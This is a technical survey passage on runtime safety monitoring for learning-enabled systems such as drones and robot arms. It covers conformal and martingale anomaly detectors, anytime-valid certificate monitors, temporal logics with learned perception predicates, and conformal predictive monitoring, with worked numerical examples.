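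Ville's inequality does not cover these detectors, because the martingale restarts with every image or window and the thresholds come from a search instead of a chosen α. The p-values are also not independent. In one normal run, the autoencoder's total rose sharply at a speed-limit sign that the network could not reconstruct, and drawing ten codes for that image repeated the same error ten times. The distance detector with *N* = 20 and *τ* = 16 raised one false alarm in all 108 runs. If *τ* refers to a natural logarithm and the p-values in each window were independent and uniform, the chance of any false alarm in those runs would be about 0.2 per cent at most.

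The second experiment used a network that turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. An attacker paints two black lines on the road to steer the car off course. The detectors were trained on 506 images and calibrated on 127, none of which contained such lines. The attack caused a crash in 69 of 105 runs, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 105. The alarms in the other 36 runs were also correct, because the input was unusual even though the car did not crash. Cai and Koutsoukos report no runs on a clean road, so the detectors' false-alarm rate in this experiment is unknown.

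The distance detector took about 2.2 milliseconds per image, less than the braking network. The autoencoder version took 37 milliseconds with ten codes. With twenty codes it took 75 milliseconds, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames, although the paper describes both methods as fast enough.

In a later set of slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos multiplies the reconstruction error by a map of how strongly each part of the image affects the monitored network's output. This should reduce false alarms from irrelevant details, such as a shadow beside the landing pad. The slides also describe a test on airport images in which aircraft and vehicles were the known classes and people were the unknown class. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, well below the near-perfect results in the rain.

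### Anytime-valid monitors for learned certificates

Three papers from October 2026 apply Ville's inequality more strictly. Their monitors are anytime-valid, meaning that the bound on false alarms holds however long the monitor runs and whenever somebody looks at the result. They need neither a calibration set nor exchangeable data. They test a precise null hypothesis about how the system moves, rather than whether inputs resemble the training set, and raise an alarm when the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough.

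A probabilistic safety guarantee may come from a barrier certificate, which is a function *B* of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. If the system starts in state *x*₀, the probability that it ever leaves the safe region is at most *B*(*x*₀). This is Ville's inequality again, with *B* in place of the gambler's capital. A drone that starts in a state where *B* = 0.02 would have at least a 98 per cent chance of staying in the safe region.

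Designers often train a neural network to serve as *B*, and the guarantee can fail when the wind or the drone's weight differs from the training data. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the null hypothesis that the expected next value of *B*, given everything observed so far, is no higher than its current value. After each step, the monitor updates its capital by the rule

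*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ (1 + *λ*ₜ (*B*ₜ₊₁ − *B*ₜ)).

If *B* rises from 0.10 to 0.13 and the stake *λ*ₜ is 5, the capital grows by 15 per cent. The monitor must fix the stake before the next state is known. The stake must not exceed 1/*B*ₜ, because a larger stake could make the capital negative. Cao and colleagues raise the stake when *B* has been rising recently and set it to zero when it has been falling.

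They simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, with 400 steps per run and α = 5 per cent. In one system with a valid certificate, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9 per cent, and in another there were no alarms. Two other systems had invalid certificates, one because of a disturbance that began at step 100 and the other because of faulty training. In each, about 80 per cent of the starting states had an alarm rate above 5 per cent. This measure overstates detection. In a later comparison that required stronger evidence early in the run, only about 47 per cent of all runs in each system raised an alarm.

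An alarm from this monitor is evidence against the certificate and does not predict an accident. In the system with the added disturbance, no run left the safe region, whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. Conversely, a system can move toward the boundary while *B* behaves as the certificate allows.

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. They introduced faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand, and stopped the arm at the first alarm. In 180 faulty runs, the monitor reduced the number that left the permitted workspace from 83 to 19, and it raised no alarms in runs without a fault. However, they had lowered the alarm threshold early in the run to react sooner, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 per cent per run. With the usual constant threshold,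 40 runs left the workspace. Some faults pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence could build up.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader family of certificates, including ones that prove that a system will eventually reach its target. The null hypothesis is that the certificate's expected change per step stays within the limit assumed in the proof. In the paper's example, a robot moves 0.01 units towards its target with probability 3/4 at each step and slips back the same distance with probability 1/4. The certificate is the remaining distance, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. The monitor scores a slip as 0.75 and a forward step as −0.25, so the expected score is zero if the model is right.

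With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the capital by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. On a slope where the robot slips half the time and makes no progress on average, the capital would typically reach 20 after about 32 steps. Losing bets on flat ground can use up much of the capital before the robot reaches the slope, and a short slope may end before the capital recovers. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore run several betting strategies in parallel, some of which give more weight to recent observations or to nearby states, and report that this improves the detection of local violations.

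### Anytime-valid monitors for stochastic models

Many safety proofs rely on a table of next-state probabilities instead of a certificate. When these probabilities are estimated from data, they are not exactly right, so a monitor that tested the exact values would eventually raise an alarm on almost any system. A robust stochastic model gives a range for each probability. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) test the null hypothesis that the true next-state probabilities lie within these ranges after every possible history.

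In their example, an agent moves along a line of cells. The model says that a command to move right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. One permissible bet multiplies the capital by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. Even at the top of the range, the expected factor is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the capital cannot grow on average while the model holds. If an unmodelled wind raises the success probability to 0.95 and the agent always moves right, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.045 per step, and the capital reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

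A bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip has an even higher expected payoff in the wind, about 1.12. But the first slip would permanently reduce the capital to zero. The monitor therefore needs bets that increase the average logarithm of the capital.

Since the monitor has no information about what has changed, it has to learn good bets from the run itself. Kurečka and colleagues compare several designs on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that tries to move left nine times out of ten. A monitor designed with knowledge of the wind would need about 130 steps to detect it. One that learns separate probabilities for each cell and action takes about 2,100, because it has to learn the wind's effect separately in every cell. Their own design can use the cell's position to pool evidence and takes about 350. An older design uses only the probability the model assigned to each outcome.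 It takes about 1,200 steps, and it never detects the wind if the agent moves left and right equally often, because the errors for the two directions cancel out.

The tests covered 925 combinations of system, change and model. In the 148 where the model was correct, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the chosen limit of 5 per cent. Missed detections were measured on about 210,000 runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. The new design missed 5 per cent of these, compared with 21.5 per cent for the cell-by-cell monitor and 15.8 per cent for the older design with an improved bet.

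For the drone, these guarantees would apply to a model of its motion. There is no table of probabilities for its next camera frame, and no practical certificate for how an anomaly score should change on average. Kurečka and colleagues also consider exchangeability tests generally unsuitable for data in which each observation depends on the last.

### A threshold that moves after each run

Designers can also keep the anomaly score and adjust its threshold during use. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor for vision-language-action models. It reads the policy's activations and raises an alarm if the highest score so far in a run exceeds the threshold. After each run, somebody reports whether the robot succeeded. The monitor then refits the last layer of the network that calculates the score, and it may also move the threshold.

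The threshold *τ* moves only after a successful run, since only a successful run can contain a false alarm:

*τ* ← *τ* + *η* (*A* − α).

Here *A* is 1 if the run raised an alarm and 0 if it did not, and the score is limited to between 0 and 1. With their settings, *η* = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one successful run in ten raises a false alarm.

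After *N* successes, the share with a false alarm differs from 10 per cent by at most 21/*N*. The bound does not assume exchangeability and holds even while the score is changing. It is loose at first, allowing 21 percentage points either way after 100 successes and about 2 after 1,000. It also covers only the average since the start, so a long period with few false alarms can offset a week with many.

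Updating after failures too would distort the threshold, because every correctly detected failure would raise it. When Jadhav and colleagues tried this on one set of simulated tasks, the monitor flagged only 29 per cent of failures, compared with 94 per cent when it updated after successes only. False alarms fell from 8.2 to 0.5 per cent of successful runs. The 94 per cent includes alarms raised after the robot had already taken longer than a success usually takes. On their main test, the monitor flagged 48 per cent of failures before the time of the shortest success, compared with 39 per cent for a version whose scoring network stayed frozen.

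The simulations began with 200 runs under normal conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions every 60 runs without signalling the changes to the monitor, for example by dimming the light, moving the camera or reducing the grip of the robot's fingers. Across six sets of tasks, the monitor raised a false alarm in 8.2 to 8.9 per cent of successful runs, close to the target of 10 per cent. The false alarm rate of the *SAFE* detector, which used a fixed conformal threshold, ranged from 8.2 to 23.2 per cent.

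Under compound drift, when the light and the objects' colours changed together, the new monitor's false-alarm rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent. The frozen version, with the same threshold rule, had a lower rate of 14 to 28 per cent. Jadhav and colleagues link the rise to the many failed runs under these conditions. On one set of tasks, 77 per cent of runs failed, which leaves about 14 successes in a block of 60. If a third of those successes have a false alarm, the threshold rises by only about 0.16 over the whole block. Refitting the score on so many failures may also raise the scores of successful runs, which would explain why the frozen version did better.

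The monitor's false-alarm rate on real robots is unknown. The researchers replayed 434 recorded runs of four policies but had only five runs to calibrate each threshold. That was too few to target a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, so they set the target at 50 per cent and reported no false-alarm results. They did measure how well the score separates failures from successes after a change of task or policy version. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.66 with refitting and 0.54 without. Before any change, refitting lowered the area from 0.62 to 0.56.

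The method depends on knowing how each run would have ended without a stop. In these tests, an alarm never interrupted a run. If a robot stopped at every alarm, nobody would know whether the run would have succeeded, so the monitor could not count false alarms. The only known successes would be runs without an alarm. Each of these lowers the threshold by 0.005, so the monitor would stop the robot more and more often.

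## Learned predicates inside temporal formulas

A drone's designers can monitor the formula "always (altitude above 5 m, or pad clear)" by applying a threshold to a trained network's output to get a yes-or-no value for "pad clear". The monitor treats this value like an altimeter reading, although it is likely to be wrong more often.

Designers have to decide whether such a predicate refers to the network's output or to the world. A monitor can evaluate "the network reports a pad" without error, because the report is part of the trace, but it can only estimate "a pad is in view". *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes published logics of both kinds. In one, pedestrian(*x*) means that *x* really is a pedestrian. In Timed Quality Temporal Logic, a formula refers to the class and probability that a detector assigned to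 an object. A formula about actual pedestrians expresses what matters for safety, but evaluating it requires the correct labels. A monitor can evaluate a formula about the detector's output at runtime, but the formula may hold even when the detector is wrong.

### Formulas over a detector's output

A temporal formula over sensor values has a fixed set of variables, but the number of objects in a camera frame varies. Engineers can create variables for a fixed number of objects, but *PerceMon* (2021) notes that this does not work for an arbitrary number. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore adds the quantifiers "for every object" and "there is an object". It also lets a formula store the time of one frame and refer to it in a later one. Each object has an identifier, a class, a probability and a bounding box, which is the rectangle the detector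 draws around it. A rule for the drone could be "whenever the detector labels an object as a person with probability above 0.8, the drone is above 5 m within one second."

Such formulas can also check whether a detector's outputs are consistent over time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha et al., 2022) includes a rule that every new object must get a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. In a sequence from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a detector violates this rule by labeling a road user as a cyclist in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third. Engineers who find the rule too strict can instead require the right class in four out of five frames, but checking this requires the correct labels. The paper cites the fatal 2018 Uber accident in Tempe, where several sensors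 detected the pedestrian but the software did not settle on one class for her and so could not predict her path.

Timed Quality Temporal Logic cannot express how regions of an image relate to one another. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic adds operators for the intersection, union and complement of regions. An engineer can then require that each car's bounding box overlaps its earlier position by at least 10 per cent over three frames, so that no car jumps suddenly to a new place, or that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point. Neither check needs the correct labels. The researchers applied the logic to public driving data and found inconsistencies in that data's labels.

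The added expressiveness increases the computation that monitoring requires. If each frame contains 30 objects, a monitor has to examine 900 pairs to compare every object in one frame with every object in another, and unrestricted use of stored times makes the problem harder. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted part of the logic whose formulas a monitor can check in polynomial time, and their tool works offline on recordings. *PerceMon* checks formulas in a closely related spatial logic while the system runs.

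None of these rules detects an error that the network repeats in every frame, such as labelling a van's roof as a landing pad. The formulas can also refer only to classes the detector was trained to recognise, so engineers may have to train another classifier before they can write a rule about a robot "holding" an object.

### Predicates from reference images

Embedding Temporal Logic avoids the fixed list of classes. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, let the engineer define a concept by supplying one or more reference images. A pretrained network converts each of them into an embedding *z*₉, and at run time it converts the current camera image into an embedding *z*. The monitor computes the distance from *z* to the nearest reference,

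*δ*(*z*) = min *d*(*z*, *z*₉),

and the predicate holds if *δ*(*z*) is at most a threshold *ε*. The engineer also chooses the distance *d*, which should suit the way the encoder was trained. "Always", "eventually" and "until" then work as usual.

In the paper's example, the reference images show a robot arm that has not yet gripped an object, and the formula requires this to remain true. The threshold is 0.409.

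| Step | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest reference | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Margin (0.409 − distance) | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.018 |

At the fourth step the arm has gripped the object and the distance exceeds the threshold, so "always" fails. The robustness value of the formula is the smallest margin, −0.018. The paper reports −0.019, probably because the distances were rounded after subtracting. Unlike a margin in metres, this value depends on the encoder and has no physical meaning.

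The monitor outputs +1 or −1 at each step, depending on the sign of the robustness value so far, and treats −1 as an alarm. It has no "undecided" verdict, so for "eventually (object gripped)" it would output −1 until the arm grips the object, even in a faultless run. An engineer using this formula has to ignore the output until a deadline has passed.

The choice of reference images also determines how the predicate treats unfamiliar scenes. The drone's designers could define "pad clear" as "close to a photograph of an empty pad" or as "not close to any photograph of an occupied pad". An image of a snow-covered pad may be far from every photograph in both sets. Under the first definition, "pad clear" is then false and the drone stays above 5 m, perhaps needlessly. Under the second, it is true and the drone is allowed to descend, even if somebody is standing on the pad. The first definition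 is safer here, but it still fails if a small child on the pad changes the embedding too little to cross the threshold.

### Which errors the threshold controls

Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold *ε* in two ways, both of which need recordings with a correct label for every frame. They describe the results by precision and recall. Precision is how often the concept is present in frames where the predicate holds, and recall is how often the predicate holds in frames where the concept is present. The first method picks the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

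For each calibration run, the second method takes the largest distance among the frames that truly show the concept, then applies the usual conformal ranking rule to these values. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, then with probability at least 1 − α the predicate holds on every frame in that run that shows the concept. The guarantee does not limit how often the predicate holds on frames that do not show the concept.

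Kapoor and colleagues recommend this threshold for safety because a missed event is often worse than a false alarm. That is true of "always not *C*", where *C* is a region to avoid, since a missed *C* hides a violation. The reverse is true of "eventually *A*", where *A* is a goal, since a missed *A* delays confirmation that the robot has arrived, while a false *A* makes the monitor report an arrival that has not happened. The drone's rule needs a conformal threshold for "pad occupied", because high recall for "pad clear" would only guarantee that the drone rarely waits above an empty pad.

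### Tests of Embedding Temporal Logic

The first test used a Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its exact position is known, so the researchers could compare the learned predicates with their true values. They generated 100 runs, split them 40/60 between calibration and testing, and set α to 0.1.

| Predicate | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
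| Goal *A* reached | Best F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Goal *A* reached | Conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Inside region *C* | Best F1 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Inside region *C* | Conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 |

For the goal, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For the region to avoid, where recall matters most, it lowered recall slightly, which means the threshold with the best F1 score was already at least as cautious here. The drop is consistent with the guarantee, which allows misses in up to one run in ten.

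These figures are per frame, so they evaluate the predicates, not the formulas. With a precision of 0.69, about three in ten frames flagged as "inside *C*" were outside it. Many of these false positives may come just before or after a real visit, but one in an otherwise safe run is enough for the monitor to report a violation of "always not *C*". The paper gives no per-run false-alarm rate for that formula. It does evaluate "reach *A*, then *B*" on whole runs, and the monitor judged all of them correctly.

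The second test covered three simulated tasks for robot arms. Kapoor and colleagues compared their predicates with PCA-kmeans and with logpZO, which scores how unfamiliar an embedding is. The table gives F1 scores.

| Task | Embedding predicates, best F1 | Embedding predicates, conformal | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
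| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Mean | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

The lead over logpZO averages 0.027 and disappears when the conformal threshold is used. On pick and place, logpZO did better. The main advantage of the reference images is that the engineer can specify which event the monitor should detect, which a general unfamiliarity score does not allow.

The third test used DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms. In five episodes, each with two to four phases, the embedding predicates reached a mean F1 score of 0.813 and identified the correct phase order in four. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B, used for comparison, reached 0.390 and got the order right in two. Five episodes are too few to rank the two methods reliably, and Qwen2-VL-2B had the higher F1 score on the only episode with four phases, 0.585 against 0.531.

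The setup of the comparison also favoured the embeddings. The vision-language model, which Kapoor and colleagues call state of the art, dates from 2024 and has only about two billion parameters. It received a frame and a description of each phase, whereas the embeddings came from an encoder trained on DROID itself. The result therefore does not show how the method compares with a current vision-language model.

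In another DROID test, a formula gave the right verdict with a nearly useless predicate. The researchers chose 25 episodes in which the arm grips an object and then releases it, and evaluated the monitor on 15 of them. It found the correct order in all 15. But the "release" predicate had a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.162 and the correct value on only 16.3 per cent of frames, which implies that it held on almost every frame. "Grip, then release" was therefore satisfied as soon as the monitor detected a grip. The test could not reveal this error because every episode did contain a release, so a monitor that always output "correct order" would also have scored 100 per cent.

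Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. A single image often cannot distinguish the two because they differ in what happened before. If the predicate only has to recognise an open gripper, the temporal formula can express that difference as "at some point the gripper holds the object, and at a later point it is open".

### How errors pass through the operators

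An automatic translation from formula to monitor can be proved correct, but the proof takes the predicate values as given. If a predicate is wrong, a correct monitor evaluates the formula correctly on a trace that doesn't match what the system did. Kapoor and colleagues call their monitor semantically correct only if, in every possible run, it agrees with a monitor that knows the true state. They can test this agreement on recorded runs, but they cannot prove it for a learned encoder.

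Temporal operators can also turn a small error rate per step into a large one per run. Suppose a predicate for *A* wrongly holds on 5 per cent of the steps where *A* is false, and errors are independent. If *A* never occurs in 20 steps, the predicate is right at every step in 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of runs. The formula "eventually *A* within 20 steps" is falsely satisfied in the other 64 per cent.

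"Always" has the same problem with the opposite error. If *A* is true at all 20 steps and the predicate misses it 5 per cent of the time, the monitor reports a false violation of "always *A*" 64 per cent of the time. It rarely misses a real violation. When *A* is false at exactly one step, the monitor misses the violation only if the predicate is wrong at that step and right at the other 19. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or 1.9 per cent.

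For "*a* until *b*", an error in either predicate can end the run early. Suppose *a* is true at steps 1 to 19 and *b* becomes true at step 20, so the formula is satisfied. Each predicate has false-positive and false-negative rates of 5 per cent. At each of the first 19 steps, the monitor outputs "satisfied" too early if it wrongly detects *b* (probability 0.05). It outputs "violated" if it does not detect *b* but misses *a* (probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). Otherwise it continues.

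| Formula over 20 steps | What really happens | Wrong result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually *A* | *A* never occurs | Satisfied | 64% |
| Eventually *A* | *A* occurs at one step | Not satisfied | 1.9% |
| Always *A* | *A* holds throughout | Violated | 64% |
| Always *A* | *A* fails at one step | Satisfied | 1.9% |
| *a* until *b* | *b* first occurs at step 20 | Satisfied too early | 44% |
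| *a* until *b* | *b* first occurs at step 20 | Violated | 42% |
| *A*, then *B* | Neither occurs | Satisfied | 28% |

A premature "satisfied" verdict is dangerous because verdicts are permanent. For example, if a monitor is checking "(not descending) until (a pad is in view)" and the camera network wrongly reports a pad at step 3, the monitor moves to its final state and will not react when the drone descends at step 10 with no pad below it.

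These figures change if the errors are dependent. If a single cause makes the predicate right at all 20 steps or wrong at all of them, "eventually *A*" is falsely satisfied in only 5 per cent of windows. If the errors are spread so that every window contains exactly one, it is falsely satisfied in every window. To keep false satisfaction to 5 per cent of windows under any kind of dependence, the error rate at each step must be no more than 0.25 per cent, which is 5 per cent divided by the 20 steps.

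### Combining the detector's probabilities

A detector usually outputs a probability, and a threshold of 0.5 discards the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. *LogSTOP* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) keeps the probabilities and combines them according to the formula. For "always car", it multiplies the probabilities that each frame shows a car. For "eventually car", it multiplies the probabilities that each frame shows no car and subtracts the product from 1. It uses logarithms to avoid very small numbers.

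The result is the probability that the formula holds only if the detector's scores are true probabilities and the events are independent, both over time and between the parts of the formula. Khare and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are rarely met, since a car in one frame is usually there in the next. If a car stays equally visible and scores 0.9 in every frame, the result is 0.9⁶ = 0.53 over six frames, which passes a threshold of 0.5, but 0.9⁷ = 0.48 over seven, which fails.

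To correct this, they lower the threshold to the score the formula would get if every frame had a probability of 0.5. For "always" over seven frames, that is 0.5⁷, or 0.008. The seven-frame video now passes, but so does one with six frames at 0.9 and one at 0.05, which scores 0.027. That tolerance is useful for searching a video archive but not for checking that a pad was clear throughout a landing.

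The adjustment does not help with the "eventually" operator. If the detector gives a 0.05 probability of a car in each of 20 empty frames, the combined score is 0.64, and the monitor reports a car even though each frame gave little evidence of one. An ordinary robustness calculation takes the maximum, 0.05, and would not report a car.

The method can also average the scores within short windows before combining them, because objects do not vanish and reappear within a fraction of a second. With windows of five frames, the 20 empty frames count as four observations, and the score falls to 0.19. But averaging also lowers the scores of brief real events. If one frame scores 0.95 for a person and the other four in its window score 0.05, the average is 0.23.

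In tests on video and speech recordings, Khare and colleagues matched clips to temporal descriptions with a balanced accuracy at least 16 per cent higher than that of large vision- and audio-language models and an earlier temporal-logic method. These were searches of stored clips, so the results do not show how often a monitor would err when it has to act during a run.

### Verdicts that survive corrupted observations

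Research on unreliable channels approaches the problem without probabilities. It began with the question of what a monitor can still conclude about the original trace when messages, such as telemetry from a drone, arrive late, damaged or not at all. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* introduces EDMon, a logic with operators for four kinds of noise: a state may be lost, replaced by another, repeated, or swapped with its neighbour. Another operator expresses what the states sent so far determine, whatever happens later. A wrong predicate value has the same effect on a formula as a replaced state, so the results for replacement also apply to learned predicates.

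If at most *l* states are wrong, observing *A* at least *k* + *l* times guarantees that *A* occurred at least *k* times. For example, if up to three of the drone's last 20 frames may be wrong, four sightings of the pad in those frames guarantee that at least one was real. The paper also proves that no weaker test on the observed trace gives this guarantee. The new test is an ordinary temporal formula, so engineers can use it in existing tools such as RTLola or R2U2.

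A known error rate can guide the choice of *l*. If false positives occur independently on 5 per cent of steps, a 20-step window in which *A* never happens has a 64 per cent chance of falsely satisfying "eventually *A*". Requiring four sightings reduces that chance to 1.6 per cent, but a real event lasting three steps or fewer will then usually go unconfirmed. An event lasting five steps still produces at least four sightings about 98 per cent of the time if the predicate misses *A* on 5 per cent of the steps where it occurs. The window has to stay short, because 600 frames would contain about 30 false positives.

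Proving that something did not happen is harder. If the monitor detects no person but may have misclassified up to three frames, it can establish only that a person appeared in at most three frames. No observed trace can prove that the pad was clear in every frame, because any frame labeled clear may be one of the misclassified ones.

The paper calls a property immune to a kind of noise if the noise never changes the monitor's verdict. It proves that, with no limit on the number of replaced states, a property is immune to replacement only if its verdict is the same for every trace. If one replacement never changes the verdict, neither does any number of them, and enough replacements turn any trace into any other of the same length. "Always eventually *a*" is immune, but only because its verdict is "undecided" for every finite trace.

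Losing states does less damage. If a monitor for "eventually *A*" has received *A*, its verdict "satisfied" is reliable, because loss cannot create an observation. For the same reason, the verdict "violated" is reliable for "always *A*". The verdict "undecided" is unreliable in both cases, because the decisive state may have been lost. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister studied such cases in 2021, and the EDMon paper corrects some of their theorems.

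A second channel can help if it fails in a different way. Suppose one channel may swap two neighbouring messages and another may replace a single message. If both report that a robot reached, gripped and lifted, in that order, the first two actions are certain. If the first channel had swapped two of the three messages, both would be in the wrong place, and the reports would differ because the second channel can replace only one. The third action remains uncertain because the first channel may have swapped it with the next message, while the second may have replaced it.

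The limit *l* is difficult to justify for a camera network because an unfamiliar scene can affect every state, whereas a damaged message usually affects only one. If fog makes the network report a pad in every frame, all 20 observations may be wrong, so no number of sightings in that window proves that there is a pad.

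## Predicting a violation before it happens

A monitor for "always (altitude above 5 m)" outputs "violated" only once the drone is below 5 m, which may be too late to climb. An anomaly score can rise before a failure, as SelfOracle's did before many crashes, but it is not specific to any one formula. In predictive monitoring, a learned model forecasts the rest of the trajectory, and the monitor evaluates the formula on both the observed part and the forecast. Every forecast has some error, so the designers also need a bound on how large that error is likely to be.

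### Bounding the error of the robustness value

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, obtain this limit by conformal prediction. They write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for numeric signals such as altitude, and give every operator a time bound so that a finite forecast is enough to evaluate the formula. A method that appeared at the same time gives similar guarantees but, unlike theirs, requires the system to be Markovian, meaning that its next state depends only on the current one.

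Their direct method calibrates the robustness value of the whole formula. The designers train a predictor, such as a recurrent network, on some recorded flights and keep *K* others for calibration. For each calibration flight, the predictor receives the readings up to a fixed time *t* and forecasts the rest. The designers then compute two robustness values, *ρ̂* from the forecast and *ρ* from what the drone really did. The score is

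*R* = *ρ̂* − *ρ*.

It is positive when the forecast was too optimistic. If δ is the permitted error probability, the usual conformal ranking gives a threshold *C*, the ⌈(*K* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest score. For a new flight that is exchangeable with the calibration flights,

P(*ρ̂* − *ρ* ≤ *C*) ≥ 1 − δ.

Rearranging the inequality inside the brackets gives a lower bound on the true value:

P(*ρ* ≥ *ρ̂* − *C*) ≥ 1 − δ.

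The monitor can compute *ρ* only after the flight ends, so at time *t* it computes *ρ̂* − *C* instead. If the result is positive, the monitor predicts that the flight will satisfy the formula.

With 19 calibration flights and δ = 0.1, *C* is the 18th smallest score, say 1.2 m. If the lowest altitude in a new flight's readings and forecast is 7.0 m, *ρ̂* is 2.0 and the lower bound is 0.8, so the monitor predicts "satisfied". If the lowest altitude is 5.9 m, the bound is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. A negative lower bound does not mean that a violation is likely, since the forecast itself stays above 5 m. To predict violations, the designers have to calibrate the opposite error, *ρ* − *ρ̂*, which gives an upper bound. If its threshold is 1.0 m, the monitor predicts "violated" when the forecast falls below 4 m. Between 4 m and 6.2 m, the verdict remains "undecided".

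The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all flights, including those with a negative bound, so a positive bound does not mean that this particular flight has a 90 per cent chance of success. If the monitor predicts "satisfied" for only 20 flights in 100, 10 of the 100 bounds can still be wrong under the guarantee, and all 10 could be among those 20. The guarantee also covers only the single prediction at time *t*, so a monitor that makes a new forecast every second needs the same correction for repeated tests as one that checks an anomaly score at every frame.

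### Bounding the errors of the predicted states

A bound of −0.3 doesn't show when the drone might sink too low or, in a longer formula, which predicate is at risk. The indirect method of Lindemann and colleagues therefore bounds the error of each predicted state. In its original form, it divides δ equally among the future steps and gives each step its own threshold. This requires a lot of data, with at least 999 calibration flights needed for finite thresholds when δ = 0.1 and there are 100 steps.

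Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, reduce this cost by using one score for the whole forecast:

*R* = max over *τ* of ‖*X*_τ − *X̂*_τ‖ / *α*_τ.

Here *X*_τ is the true state at step *τ*, *X̂*_τ is the predicted state, and *α*_τ is the largest error at that step in a separate set of recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, every future state lies within *Cα*_τ of its prediction, where the threshold *C* is the same for all steps. The monitor takes the worst value of each predicate within that distance and combines these values according to the formula. In the following example, *C* is 0.8.

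| Seconds ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast altitude (m) | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| *α* (m) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Permitted error *Cα* (m) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Worst margin above 5 m | 2.6 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

"Always" takes the minimum, −0.4, so the monitor cannot predict that the property will hold. But an operator can see that the problem lies three seconds ahead and comes partly from uncertainty in the forecast.

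The formula must not contain negations, because a lower bound on a predicate becomes an upper bound on its negation. Engineers can always remove negations by rewriting the formula, for example by replacing "not above 5 m" with "at or below 5 m".

Measuring prediction error as a distance between whole states can make the monitor needlessly cautious. If the predictor is often 1.6 m off sideways, the monitor has to assume that the drone could also be 1.6 m lower than predicted. A variant by Zhao and colleagues therefore calibrates the error in each predicate's margin, again divided by a typical error for that step. Both variants are more cautious than the direct method because they require every error at every step to stay within its limit, although the formula's value may depend on only one of those errors.

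### When real flights differ from the calibration flights

Designers often calibrate in a simulator, and the real drone behaves differently. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues assume that the distance between the distributions of calibration and real trajectories is at most *ε*. They measure this distance with an f-divergence. The simplest f-divergence is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If one real flight in twenty takes place in snow and no calibration flight did, the distance is at least 0.05.

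"The score is at most *C*" is itself an event, so its probability can fall by no more than *ε*. The designers compensate by demanding a probability of 1 − δ + *ε* on the calibration data, which raises the rank of the threshold to

*k* = ⌈(*K* + 1)(1 − δ + *ε*)⌉.

With 99 calibration flights and δ = 0.1, setting *ε* = 0.04 moves the threshold from the 90th to the 94th smallest score. At *ε* = 0.09, the threshold is the 99th score, which is the largest. Once *ε* reaches δ, no finite threshold exists, no matter how many flights the designers record.

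If the real distance *ε*′ exceeds *ε*, the guaranteed probability drops to 1 − δ + *ε* − *ε*′. For example, if designers allowed for a distance of 0.04 and the real distance was 0.15, the guarantee would drop from 90 to 79 per cent. The method does not detect when this happens. If all the real flights take place in snow and none of the calibration flights did, the distance between the trajectories can be as large as 1, and no guarantee remains.

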